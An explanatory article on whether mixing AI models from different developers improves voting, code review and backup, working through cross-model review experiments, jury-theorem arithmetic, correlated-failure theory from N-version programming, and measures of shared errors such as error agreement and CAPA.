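# Does diversity among AI systems improve resilience and verification, or only add coordination cost?

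## What diversity among AI systems is meant to buy

Model diversity means building a system from AI models with different training instead of several copies of one model. Designers add a second model as a voter, reviewer or backup, and they expect it to fail on different cases from the first. The idea is older than AI. Safety engineers have had separate teams write the same program, a method called N-version programming, and ecologists have long studied whether diverse communities of species withstand disturbance better than uniform ones. The evidence for AI systems is mostly from 2025 and 2026, and it conflicts.

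Most of it concerns language models, which are programs that learn from large bodies of text how a text is likely to continue, so they can answer questions or write code. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and developers usually charge by the token. An agent is a language model inside a loop of ordinary software, which lets it plan a task, use tools such as a test runner, look at the results and try again. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with known answers or automatic tests, that researchers use to score models.

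Suppose a software team has a coding agent write each change and a second copy of the same model review it. The team wonders whether to pay for a reviewer from a different developer. GitHub, the code-hosting company, already offers one. According to its *About the rubber duck agent*, the critic in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool runs on a different model from the one writing the code because it is then "less likely to share the same blind spots". In May GitHub (2026) extended the feature, so Anthropic's Claude now reviews the work of OpenAI's GPT as well as the reverse.

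In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 and tested every pairing of writer and reviewer. The reviewer read the problem and the draft, could not run the code, and had to submit a final program.

| Writer | Reviewer | Problems solved | Cost per task | Time per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
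| Codex | none | 71.6% | $0.19 | 39 s |
| Codex | Codex | 84.5% | $0.31 | 68 s |
| Codex | Claude | 89.7% | $0.44 | 112 s |
| Claude | none | 91.4% | $0.23 | 86 s |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | $0.39 | 136 s |
| Claude | Codex | 82.8% | $0.38 | 118 s |

Xiang and colleagues found that Claude's review improved programs written by Codex, while Codex's review made Claude's results worse, repairing 3 failed programs but breaking 13 that worked. Claude was also the better programmer, so the gain from its review may reflect greater ability rather than the benefit of a second, different model. The researchers concede that their design cannot fully separate the direction of review from the gap in ability.

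Before bringing in a different model, a team can try the simpler change of having the same model review its work in a new conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models rate an action more favourably when they judge it in the conversation that produced it than when they judge the same action in a new one. If a team moves directly from self-review in one conversation to review by a different developer's model in another, the new conversation may account for part of the gain.

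### Three jobs for a second model

The most familiar use of diversity is to outvote errors. Several models answer the same question and the system returns the most common answer, so two models that are right can outvote a third that is wrong. The classical case for this, Condorcet's jury theorem, assumes voters who err independently. The vote fails when the most common answer is wrong. *RAL2M* (2026), a paper on automated service systems, describes a typical case, in which several weaker models with similar errors outvote a stronger model that had the right answer. In code generation, Vallecillos Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) call this a "popularity trap" in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*. In *Wavering Oracles* (2026), a vote among seven models scored 88.6%, well below the 95.3% scored by the best of the seven. When the vote fails, the user still sees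 a majority, which looks like a reason for confidence.

A second model can help detect errors without producing the right answer, because a well-founded objection is enough to hold a change back and send it to a test or a person. Two models are enough for this, whereas a vote between two models that disagree ends in a tie. When GitHub launched its critic, it gave the example of a loop that overwrote the same entry on every pass and so dropped three of four categories from every search, with no error message. A model in this role, called a verifier, can approve bad work because it has the same weakness as the writer. *The End of Code Review* (2026) raises this risk for security flaws in code that one model family both writes and reviews. A verifier can also object to good work, and the harm this does depends on what the verifier is allowed to do. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues,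 the reviewer's rewrite went straight into the final program, while GitHub's critic can only comment and leaves the decision to the agent that wrote the code.

The last purpose of diversity is to keep a service running. If one developer's model goes down, or the developer withdraws it, the system switches to another developer's model. It is easy to see when this fails, because the backup also goes down or does the task too poorly to take over.

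A pair of models can be good at one of these jobs and useless at another, so whether a system is diverse enough depends on the job. Two models from different developers that make identical mistakes would add nothing as voters or reviewers, but each could still stand in for the other during an outage. Two models with unrelated mistakes would make a good reviewing pair, but if they ran in the same data centre they would be bad backups, because one outage could stop both.

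### What can differ

The developer is the easiest thing to vary and to count. A model family is a narrower group of models that share a base architecture and lineage, usually from one developer. Knowing the developer and family of two models is not enough to tell whether they learned the same things, because developers train on overlapping internet text and some build on one another's models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on nearly every question that both missed, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Differences in training data probably matter more, but only a team that trains its own models can vary the data directly. A team that rents models often cannot find out what they were trained on.

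Agents can also differ without using different models. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) counts agents as diverse if they differ in their underlying model, their prompt or persona (such as an instruction to answer as a certain kind of expert), their decoding strategy (the rule for picking each next token) or the tools they can use. This definition is reasonable, but it means that a result about "diverse agents" may not be about different models. In one of the paper's experiments, only the personas changed and the pool of models stayed the same.

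Agents can also be given different evidence. One reviewer might get only the code, and another the code and the test output. For the software team, this could matter more than the choice of developer, because a second copy of the same model, given a failing test, may well catch a bug that a different model misses by reading alone. Xiang and colleagues expect that their read-only set-up understates what a reviewer could do if it were able to run the code.

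### Functional and response diversity

A distinction from ecology sorts these differences by what they protect against. Functional diversity is variety in what organisms do. ACER's *Word Wednesday* (2017), an explainer by ecosystem resilience researchers, lists how they obtain food, grow, move, reproduce and interact. Response diversity is variety in how organisms that do the same thing react to the same disturbance.

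In an orchard, for example, honeybees pollinate the trees but mostly stay in the hive during a cold spring. If bumblebees, which fly at lower temperatures, visit the same trees, the fruit still sets. The two species provide response diversity because they do the same job but react differently to cold. Earthworms would make the orchard more functionally diverse, but they wouldn't help the fruit set in a cold spring.

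Several parts must therefore be able to do the same job, which ecologists call functional redundancy, and they must also react differently to whatever goes wrong. *Resilience as pathway diversity* (2019) describes this second property, response diversity, as a complement to functional redundancy that further improves resilience. Infrastructure engineers use a similar pair of ideas. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) defines redundancy as the number of parts that can carry out a function and so replace one that breaks, such as a backup communication system, while diversity is meant to keep those parts from failing together.

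*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) applies this distinction to AI. In a mixed team, meaning a group of agents that run on different models, one agent might plan, another write code and a third search documents. The team is functionally diverse and may accomplish more than any of its members could alone. But functional diversity doesn't provide backup. If the planner misreads the task, the error passes to the other agents because none of them is also doing the planner's job.

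One model can cover for another only if both work on the same case. Both may still be wrong, and only a difference in how they react to the case can prevent that. If the second model reacts as the first does, the system gains what Tieman and Markou call nominal redundancy, meaning one more vote or reviewer but no more protection. They therefore argue that the number of agents, developers or model families is a poor guide to whether a system's models will fail together. Differences in output can also mislead. In their tests on 38 models, differences in the meaning of what two models wrote did not predict fewer shared wrong answers once the researchers controlled for a measure of how the models put their text together.

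Response diversity also depends on the disturbance. Two models might give different answers to a difficult tax law question, but both follow the same malicious instruction hidden in a web page and both become unreachable when a cloud provider has an outage.

### The dispute

Researchers who favour mixing models point out that models trained differently make partly different errors. Yang and colleagues argue that identical agents soon repeat one another, so each additional copy adds less new information, while a different agent can still add some. In their experiments, two diverse agents matched or beat sixteen identical ones. Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025) offer more guarded support in *The ORCA Benchmark*. They gave everyday calculation problems to models from five developers and found that the models often failed together but made different kinds of error, which they describe as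 partial complementarity. Even two wrong answers can be useful if they differ, because the disagreement shows that at least one is wrong.

One argument against mixing models is that their errors overlap too much. Kim and colleagues found correlated errors across hundreds of models, meaning that the models failed on the same cases more often than they would if they failed independently. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even across developers and architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, report the same trend and worry about its effect on schemes in which one model supervises another. If the trend continues, each new generation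 of models will offer less diversity, but a second model will still have to be paid for, connected and maintained.

The other argument is about quality, since adding different models to the best one usually means adding worse ones. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, a Princeton study of systems in which one model merges several answers into a single reply. In most of their tests, the reply was better when all the answers came from the strongest model than when they came from several models. This objection has some force even where the models' errors differ, because something still has to filter out a weak model's unusual mistakes.

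Much of the disagreement is about whether anything can filter them out. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, argue that earlier studies contradict each other because they blended answers, which loses the advantage of having one outstanding candidate in a varied set. In their experiment, a mixed team did well when a judge picked one answer, but when the team took a majority vote, it did no better than chance against a single model. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models and takes a position between the two camps. He finds that gains come from models that fail on different questions, as advocates of mixing hold, but that a combination still rarely beats the best single model unless the system has a strong signal for which model to trust on which question.

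### What a mixed team has to beat

Some of the conflict also comes from the choice of comparison. A mixed team should beat the most accurate of its models used alone, but beating the average member is much easier. In one comparison by Yang and colleagues, three small models together outperformed the average of the three working singly. A buyer can't tell from that result whether to keep all three or just the best.

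Diversity should also beat repeated sampling of one model at equal cost. Repeated sampling, also called self-consistency, means asking one model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. *Harnessing the Wisdom of LLM Crowds through Complementarity-Driven Iterative Collaboration* (2026) contrasts this "self-ensemble", which makes a single model more reliable but cannot draw on the strengths of any other, with ensembles of different models. The comparison matters because extra attempts often improve results even when the same model makes them. For reviewing, the equivalent is a second pass by the same model, and GitHub's launch announcement lacks that comparison. A GPT reviewer closed about three quarters of the gap between Claude Sonnet and the larger Claude Opus, but the company gave no figure for Sonnet with a second Sonnet as reviewer. The announcement therefore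 doesn't show how much of the gain came from using a different model family and how much from having a review at all.

Xiang and colleagues ran both of the comparisons the software team needs. Claude's review added 18 points to the score of Codex's drafts. Codex's own review would have added 13 points at a lower cost, so the different and stronger reviewer added 5 more points, or six problems out of 116. Claude working alone scored higher than Codex with Claude as reviewer, at about half the cost.

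"Equal cost" has to include coordination cost, meaning the extra tokens, money, delay and new errors that come from making several models work together. GitHub acknowledges the added delay and model usage in its documentation, but argues that catching mistakes early can make up for them. That is plausible for long tasks, where an early wrong decision can spoil hours of later work, but much less plausible for a short contest problem.

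A backup model has to be evaluated differently, because it takes over when the best single model is unreachable and can't be sampled again. The evaluation should compare the cost of keeping the backup connected and tested with the hours of lost service it would cover.

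## The arithmetic of shared errors

The French mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. It applies to a group that chooses between two options by majority vote, like a jury deciding between guilty and not guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that it rests on two assumptions. Every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and the voters err independently, so one voter's mistake is no evidence about anyone else's. If both hold, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows, approaching 100% (the group must have an odd number of members, to avoid ties).

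If three models are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.1% of questions (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) and exactly two are wrong on 2.7% (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9). The majority is therefore wrong on 2.8%. With nine such models, the majority would be wrong on less than 0.1%, which would make a panel of cheap models more accurate than almost any single model.

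### A common cause

Voters' errors can be correlated even if the voters never communicate. If a witness lies convincingly, jurors who never speak to each other will still tend to make the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared ways of thinking and shared conditions, such as noise or heat, as common causes of correlated errors. Two models that never see each other's answers can likewise both misread the same ambiguous question.

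Suppose that something misleads all the models on 4% of questions, and that each model errs independently on 6.25% of the rest. Each is still wrong on 10% of questions overall, so testing the models one at a time would not reveal the difference. But the vote is wrong much more often than it would be if all the errors were independent.

| Models voting | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, common cause on 4% of questions |
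| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 4.2% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 4.01% |

More voters of the same kind can never bring the error below 4%, because on those questions the vote is unanimous and wrong.

Reliability engineers measure this problem with the β-factor, the probability that when one component fails, a common cause has made the others fail too. In the example it is 4% divided by 10%, or 0.4. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites earlier work on hardware that put β between 0.07 and 0.4, so the example is at the pessimistic end. He also repeats a calculation from that work for a system that needs two of its three components to work and may fail no more than once in a thousand uses. If failures were independent, each component could fail 1.8% of the time. Allowing for common causes lowered that limit to about 0.5%.

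It is unclear how β changes as components improve. Methods that make components more reliable might remove shared and private faults at the same rate, or they might remove mostly private ones. Littlewood found little hard evidence either way. In the example above, halving the independent errors without changing the common cause would cut each model's error rate from 10% to 7%. The error rate of a three-model vote would fall only from 5.1% to 4.3%, and β would rise to 0.57. That would fit Kim and colleagues' finding that the errors of more accurate models overlap more.

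### Joint failure and effective votes

Usually nobody can see the common cause, only how often the models fail together. For two models that are each wrong with probability p, the probability of a joint failure, meaning that both are wrong on the same case, is

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1−p)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always fail on the same cases. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0, both are wrong on 1% of cases. With ρ = 0.4, both are wrong on 4.6%, so when one model errs, the other errs too 46% of the time. Correlation matters relatively more for accurate models. If each is wrong on only 1% of cases and ρ is still 0.4, joint failures are about 40 times as common as independence would predict.

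If a designer uses the second model to detect errors, the formula gives the worst case, because two wrong models can still disagree when a question has more than two possible answers.

For more than two models, researchers often convert the correlation into effective votes, the number of independent voters that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. If k models have the same correlation ρ between every pair, the formula is

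effective votes = k / (1 + (k−1)ρ)

The formula for effective votes comes from the variance of an average. If each error scores 1 and each correct answer scores 0, averaging k independent scores divides the variance by k. A correlation of ρ between each pair of scores multiplies the result by 1 + (k−1)ρ, so k models are equivalent to k/(1 + (k−1)ρ) independent votes. With ρ = 0.4, three models are equivalent to 1.7 votes and nine to 2.1. Adding more models can never raise the total above 1/ρ, which here is 2.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the formula to a panel of nine AI judges and finds about two effective votes. Correlations are rarely exactly equal, as the formula assumes, so the paper checks the result with a second method that doesn't need this assumption.

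The number of effective votes is easy to misread as a prediction of how accurate a majority vote will be. Two sets of three models can have identical error rates, pairwise correlations and effective votes, and still vote very differently:

| How the three models fail | Each model wrong | Any given pair both wrong | Effective votes | Majority wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three together on 4.6% of questions, each alone on 5.4% | 10% | 4.6% | 1.7 | 4.6% |
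| Each pair together on its own 4.6% of questions, each model alone on 0.8% | 10% | 4.6% | 1.7 | 13.8% |

When the models fail in pairs, the vote is wrong more often than any one of them, because two wrong models always outvote the third and joint failures occur on three times as many questions. Measuring how well a vote works therefore requires tallying the models' votes on each question.

### Why independent work still fails together

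Neither formula explains where the correlation comes from. Eckhardt and Lee, who were studying N-version programming at NASA, found one source that is almost impossible to avoid in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture the problem, because the chance that several programs fail together varies from one input to the next.

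Their model starts from all the programs that teams might write to meet a given specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of those programs that fail on it, so θ measures how difficult the input is. Now pick two programs at random, without letting the choice of one affect the other. On a particular input, both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Over all inputs, the probability that both fail is the average of θ², and by the definition of variance

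E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E means the average over inputs. The first term is what independence would predict. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which can't be negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard. So even if two teams never communicate, their programs will on average fail together more often than independent ones. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins under conditions that vary. If each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the two conditions are equally common, each lands tails half the time overall. But both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%, although neither coin affects the other.

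The effect can be small or very large. Suppose half of a model's questions are about arithmetic, where models of its kind are wrong 2% of the time, and half are about law, where they are wrong 18% of the time. The average is 10%, and two such models are both wrong on 1.64% of questions, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The common-cause example is a more extreme case of the same effect. There θ is 1 on 4% of questions and 0.0625 on the rest, so two models are both wrong on 4.4% of questions and ρ is 0.375. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. A random program fails 0.58% of the time and a random pair fails together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

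Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how this affects a majority vote. In one of their cases, about 99% of inputs caused no program to fail, and each of the rest caused at most 10% of programs to fail. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would have taken five versions if failures were independent, but it took seventeen when difficulty varied. They had no data for estimating the difficulty figures and chose them themselves, so the case shows how wrong an assumption of independence can be, but the error may not be typical.

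As the number of versions grows, the vote comes to fail only on inputs that most versions get wrong. If 60% of all possible programs fail on some input, adding versions makes the vote more likely to fail on it. In another hypothetical case, seven versions were the best number and any more raised the failure rate. Philosophers later built the same limit into a jury theorem. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours, voters are usually more likely to be right than wrong, but on some questions the evidence misleads most of them. Larger groups still do better, but they remain fallible however large they get.

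The statistical model also applies to repeated sampling from one AI model, with the AI model's possible answers replacing the possible programs. θ(x) is then the chance that a new answer to question x is wrong. Answers to the same question are independent, but an AI model that misinterprets a question tends to do so every time, which pushes θ towards 0 or 1 and makes its variance across questions large. Voting therefore removes occasional errors but not these repeated misinterpretations.

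### Different methods

A different model might help if it finds different questions hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions built by different methods, for example in different programming languages or with different kinds of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the probability that both versions fail is

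E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, which takes the place of the variance, is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if each does well where the other does badly. So deliberate diversity could in principle produce fewer shared errors than independence would. Suppose model A is wrong on 2% of arithmetic questions and 18% of legal ones, and model B has the reverse error rates. Both are wrong on 0.36% of questions of either kind, compared with 1% if their errors were independent and 1.64% for two independent samples from A.

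Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They expect it to be positive, but smaller than the variance would be if both versions came from the same method. In that case, using two equally good methods makes joint failure less likely than using one, but more likely than if the versions failed independently. This result applies to systems that fail only if every version fails, which is roughly true of a writer and a reviewer who can each stop a bad change. Littlewood and Miller found no such simple rule for a vote among three versions. Littlewood and colleagues explain that one can construct three equally reliable methods whose diverse versions do worse in a vote than versions from a single method. This can happen when versions fail in pairs, as the models above did.

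Even with only two models, low covariance isn't enough to make a good pair. If model C is wrong on 30% of each kind of question, the covariance between its difficulty and A's is zero, which is lower than for two samples from A. But A and C are both wrong on 3% of questions, almost twice as many as two samples from A. Conversely, Littlewood and colleagues point out that two methods that are individually worse can make the best pair because they are so different.

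All of these results are averages over programs that teams might write. A particular pair may be much better or worse than average, and two programs that fail on different inputs never fail together. For two finished versions, the probability of joint failure is the product of their error rates plus the covariance of their actual errors, and measuring that covariance requires running both on the same cases. The theory is a good reason not to assume that errors are independent, and the Knight–Leveson experiment of 1986 also rejected that assumption for programs written by people. But the theory doesn't determine how far from independence two given models are.

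### Unequal voters

Condorcet also assumed that all voters are equally accurate. When they aren't, a majority vote can be less accurate than its best member, even if errors are independent. Take three models with independent errors and accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70%. At least two of them are right 86.8% of the time, compared with 90% for the best model alone. The two weaker models correct the best model's error on 4.9% of questions, but they outvote its correct answer on 8.1%.

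A majority vote among three models can be less accurate than the best model alone. A model with 90% accuracy has odds of 9 to 1 of being right, and one with 70% accuracy has odds of about 2.3 to 1. If two 70% models make independent errors and agree with each other against the 90% model, their combined odds are 2.3 × 2.3, or about 5.4 to 1, so the stronger model is more likely to be right even though it loses the vote. The vote breaks even when the weaker models are each 75% accurate, because their combined odds are then 3 × 3, or 9 to 1. Above that accuracy, adding them helps. If they tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence, and they need to be more than 75% accurate to break even.

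For this reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls differences in competence the main threat to the idea that larger groups decide better. It distinguishes these differences from diversity, since two voters can be right equally often for quite different reasons. A designer would like models that are equally accurate for different reasons, but in practice the models that differ most from the best one may also be much weaker.

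### Can diversity beat ability?

A well-known theorem appears to show that weakness matters much less. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, argued that a team picked at random from a large pool can do better than a team of the pool's best individual performers. Their teams search for a solution instead of voting on one. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* describes the simulation, in which the possible solutions are points on a circle with random values. Each agent has its own rule for which points ahead to check, and it moves whenever it finds a higher value. When it gets stuck, the next agent continues from that point, and the team stops when no agent can find a higher value.

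The theorem assumes that one agent is better than all the others, that even this agent sometimes gets stuck, and that some agent in the population can improve on any solution short of the best. In a large enough random pool, the top performers will all be copies of the best agent, so they all get stuck in the same places. When a large enough random team reaches one of those places, at least one member can make progress, so the team always reaches the best solution.

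The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, called the argument fundamentally flawed. Her main objection is that the theorem is little more than a simple observation about copies of the best agent. Copies add nothing to a search, and the assumptions guarantee that a sufficiently varied team can always continue the search, so the conclusion follows almost at once. The theorem doesn't compare diverse agents with several able agents who differ a little, which is the choice most people have in mind. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) goes further, proving that ability beats diversity under different assumptions, although its stated aim is not to undermine the importance of diversity.

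Defenders of the idea can give up the general claim and keep the mechanism. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* argues that experts at a task tend to search in similar ways, while a varied group explores more and is less likely to get stuck all at once. A random group is likely to be more varied than a group of experts only under certain conditions, which include a problem with many local optima and a large choice of search methods. The political theorists Landemore and Sakai, in *Revisiting Plato’s Cave*, concede that the theorem is controversial and its picture of deliberation crude. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated the simulations and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

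Thompson's objection seems right about the theorem, and it is even stronger for language models, because two samples from the same model can differ. Copies of one model are therefore more useful than the theorem assumes, and a mixed team has to beat a stronger baseline. The mechanism could still work where a system can measure progress. In the simulation, every agent gets the value of each point it checks, so a weak agent can contribute a good step and its bad ones do no damage. A coding team with thorough automatic tests is in a similar position, since it needs only one working program, however many attempts fail. In a majority vote, by contrast, a weak model's bad answers count as much as its good ones.

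## Measuring whether models fail together

To find out whether two models fail together, a team runs both on the same tasks, with known answers, and records which tasks each model gets wrong. It compares the number of tasks both got wrong with the number expected if their errors were independent. Then it checks whether the wrong answers match.

Take 1,000 tasks on which model A errs on 100, model B errs on 120, and both err on 60:

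| | B right | B wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A right | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| A wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

If the errors were independent, B would be wrong on 12% of A's errors, just as it is on tasks in general, and there would be 12 joint failures. There are 60. When two models have different error rates, the formula for joint failure becomes

P(both wrong) = p_A p_B + ρ √(p_A(1−p_A) p_B(1−p_B))

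Here 0.06 = 0.012 + ρ × 0.0975, so the correlation ρ is about 0.49.

A correlation of 0.49 is hard to base a decision on. It is more useful to know that B is right on 40 of A's 100 errors, while an independent model with B's accuracy would be right on about 88. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) define coverage as the share of the more accurate model's errors that the other model exposes by disagreeing. On yes-or-no tasks, B's coverage would be 40%.

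Now suppose each task has four options, and A and B choose the same wrong option on 45 of their 60 joint failures. Their error agreement is 75%, compared with about 33% if they picked wrong options at random. They choose different wrong options on the other 15. They also disagree on the 40 tasks that only A fails, so comparing their answers exposes 55 of A's errors.

Random picking is a crude baseline because some wrong options attract almost all models. To assess a pair of models, Tieman and Markou instead use all the other models to estimate how often wrong answers coincide on each question. They count the pair as unusually similar only if it shares more wrong answers than this estimate predicts.

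The precision of these figures depends on the number of errors, which can be small even in a large test. With 100 errors by A, the 95% confidence interval for B's 40% runs from about 30% to 50%. If the team had used only 100 tasks, with A wrong on 10 and B right on 4 of those, the interval would run from 12% to 74%.

### Errors in the measurement

A faulty answer key makes models look more alike than they are. If the key is wrong and both models give the true answer, they count as failing together with the same wrong answer. Faulty grading can also distort the count. Chen's first grading program misread long-winded answers, and correcting it changed one model's measured accuracy by 26 percentage points.

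The format of the test can also produce patterns that look like shared gaps in knowledge. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter instead of the question. Teams that use multiple-choice tests should therefore shuffle the options.

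In daily use there is usually no answer key, so Gorbett and colleagues give two models pairs of statements in which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both statements, they must have made a shared error, and nobody needs to know which statement is true. The count of such cases is a minimum, because when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors.

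### Error agreement across hundreds of models

Kim and colleagues measured error agreement on two public leaderboards. One, run by the AI platform Hugging Face, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford's Helm, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions and is the source of the 60% figure given earlier. Average error agreement on Hugging Face was lower, at 42%, but it exceeded chance by more, because most of its questions have ten options and random wrong answers would match only 12.7% of the time. Error agreement was above chance for every pair of models on Hugging Face and for 97.5% of pairs on Helm.

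The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, in 1,800 combinations, and rated 450 combinations by hand. Since the ratings were numbers, they calculated how far each model's ratings differed from the human ones and correlated these differences between models. This treats the human ratings as correct, although the researchers point out that such judgements are subjective.

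They then used regression to estimate how much each shared feature adds to the similarity of a pair's errors. The bottom row of this table is the sum of their three coefficients for accuracy.

| | Hugging Face | Helm | Résumés |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting level | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
| Same developer | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 (not significant) |
| Same base architecture | +0.076 | no data | no data |
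| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +0.050 | +0.135 | +0.086 |

On Helm, accuracy affected similarity about six times as much as a shared developer did. On Hugging Face, sharing both a developer and an architecture raised two models' similarity by 0.142, more than being accurate did. A buyer who avoids closely related models will therefore remove only part of the similarity. The features in the regression explained between 34% and 61% of the variation, so a good deal depends on the particular pair.

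Error agreement doesn't measure how often both models are wrong. Two models that fail together on 1% of tasks, always with the same wrong answer, have an error agreement of 100%, yet they are a safer pair than two models that fail together on 10% of tasks and give the same wrong answer on half of those. A less worrying possible explanation for the link with accuracy is that, as models improve, the questions they still miss may increasingly be trick questions or have faulty answer keys. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for differences in question difficulty, and that accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are close to the right one.

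### Adjusting for chance agreement

Simply counting how often two models agree makes accurate models look alike. Two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 82% of tasks. Goel and colleagues designed a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) to correct for this while still counting shared wrong answers:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

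Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies as the measured pair would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means the pair agrees as often as expected, and 1 is the maximum.

In the example, A and B give the same answer on the 840 tasks both get right and on 45 that both get wrong, or 88.5% of the total. Expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.88 for right answers plus 0.1 × 0.12 × 1/3 for matching wrong ones, or 79.6%. CAPA is therefore 0.089/0.204, or 0.44. If A and B had never chosen the same wrong option, CAPA would be 0.22, although both would still fail on the same 60 tasks.

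The full version of CAPA uses the probability each model gives to every option. So if one model favours an option by 51 to 49 and the other favours the alternative by the same margin, CAPA treats them as nearly identical instead of as opposites. When a developer doesn't release these probabilities, researchers can use the chosen answers alone.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from Hugging Face's leaderboard. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its band. Average similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, and in all 14 subjects of one of them, MMLU-Pro. An older measure, which adjusts for accuracy but ignores which wrong answer a model gave, also rose. A measure of the distance between the models' probabilities, which doesn't adjust for accuracy, showed no clear trend.

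Kim's and Goel's teams agree, which is reassuring, but their evidence overlaps because both used the Hugging Face leaderboard. The models they studied also date from early 2025 or earlier.

### Forecasts and outcomes nobody could foresee

A correlation in forecasting errors is harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The error correlations for the three pairs of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77. Because the models might have learned some outcomes in training, Spiro also recalculated the average without the 154 questions on which all three were very confident and right, and it was 0.78. Spiro concludes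 that the models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

The same outcome enters every model's error, so errors can be correlated even when the forecasts are independent. Suppose each question concerns an event with a 30% chance, and two forecasters each toss their own coin to decide whether to say 20% or 40%. Both forecasts are far too low when the event happens and too high when it doesn't. The outcome contributes a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to each error and the coin adds 0.01, so the error correlation is 0.21/0.22, or about 0.95.

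Spiro's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the 0.77 correlation between models' errors comes from unforeseeable outcomes. The Brier score, the average squared error of a forecast, was between 0.16 and 0.18 for the models and 0.084 for the Metaculus community. The community's errors include everything it couldn't foresee, so unforeseeable outcomes contribute at most 0.084. The variance of the models' errors was about 0.16, so these outcomes could make up as much as half of it, which would give a correlation of about 0.5 between models whose errors were otherwise unrelated. The rest of the 0.77 could come from shared misjudgement, or from news that the community had and the models lacked, since the models saw only a question's title and background.

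Spiro compares the models' error correlation of 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among human forecasters. The comparison would mean more if the earlier research had used the same questions and definition of error. All three models also overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of shared misjudgement. The correlation doesn't capture this bias because it ignores averages, and bad luck is unlikely to explain so large a bias over 568 questions.

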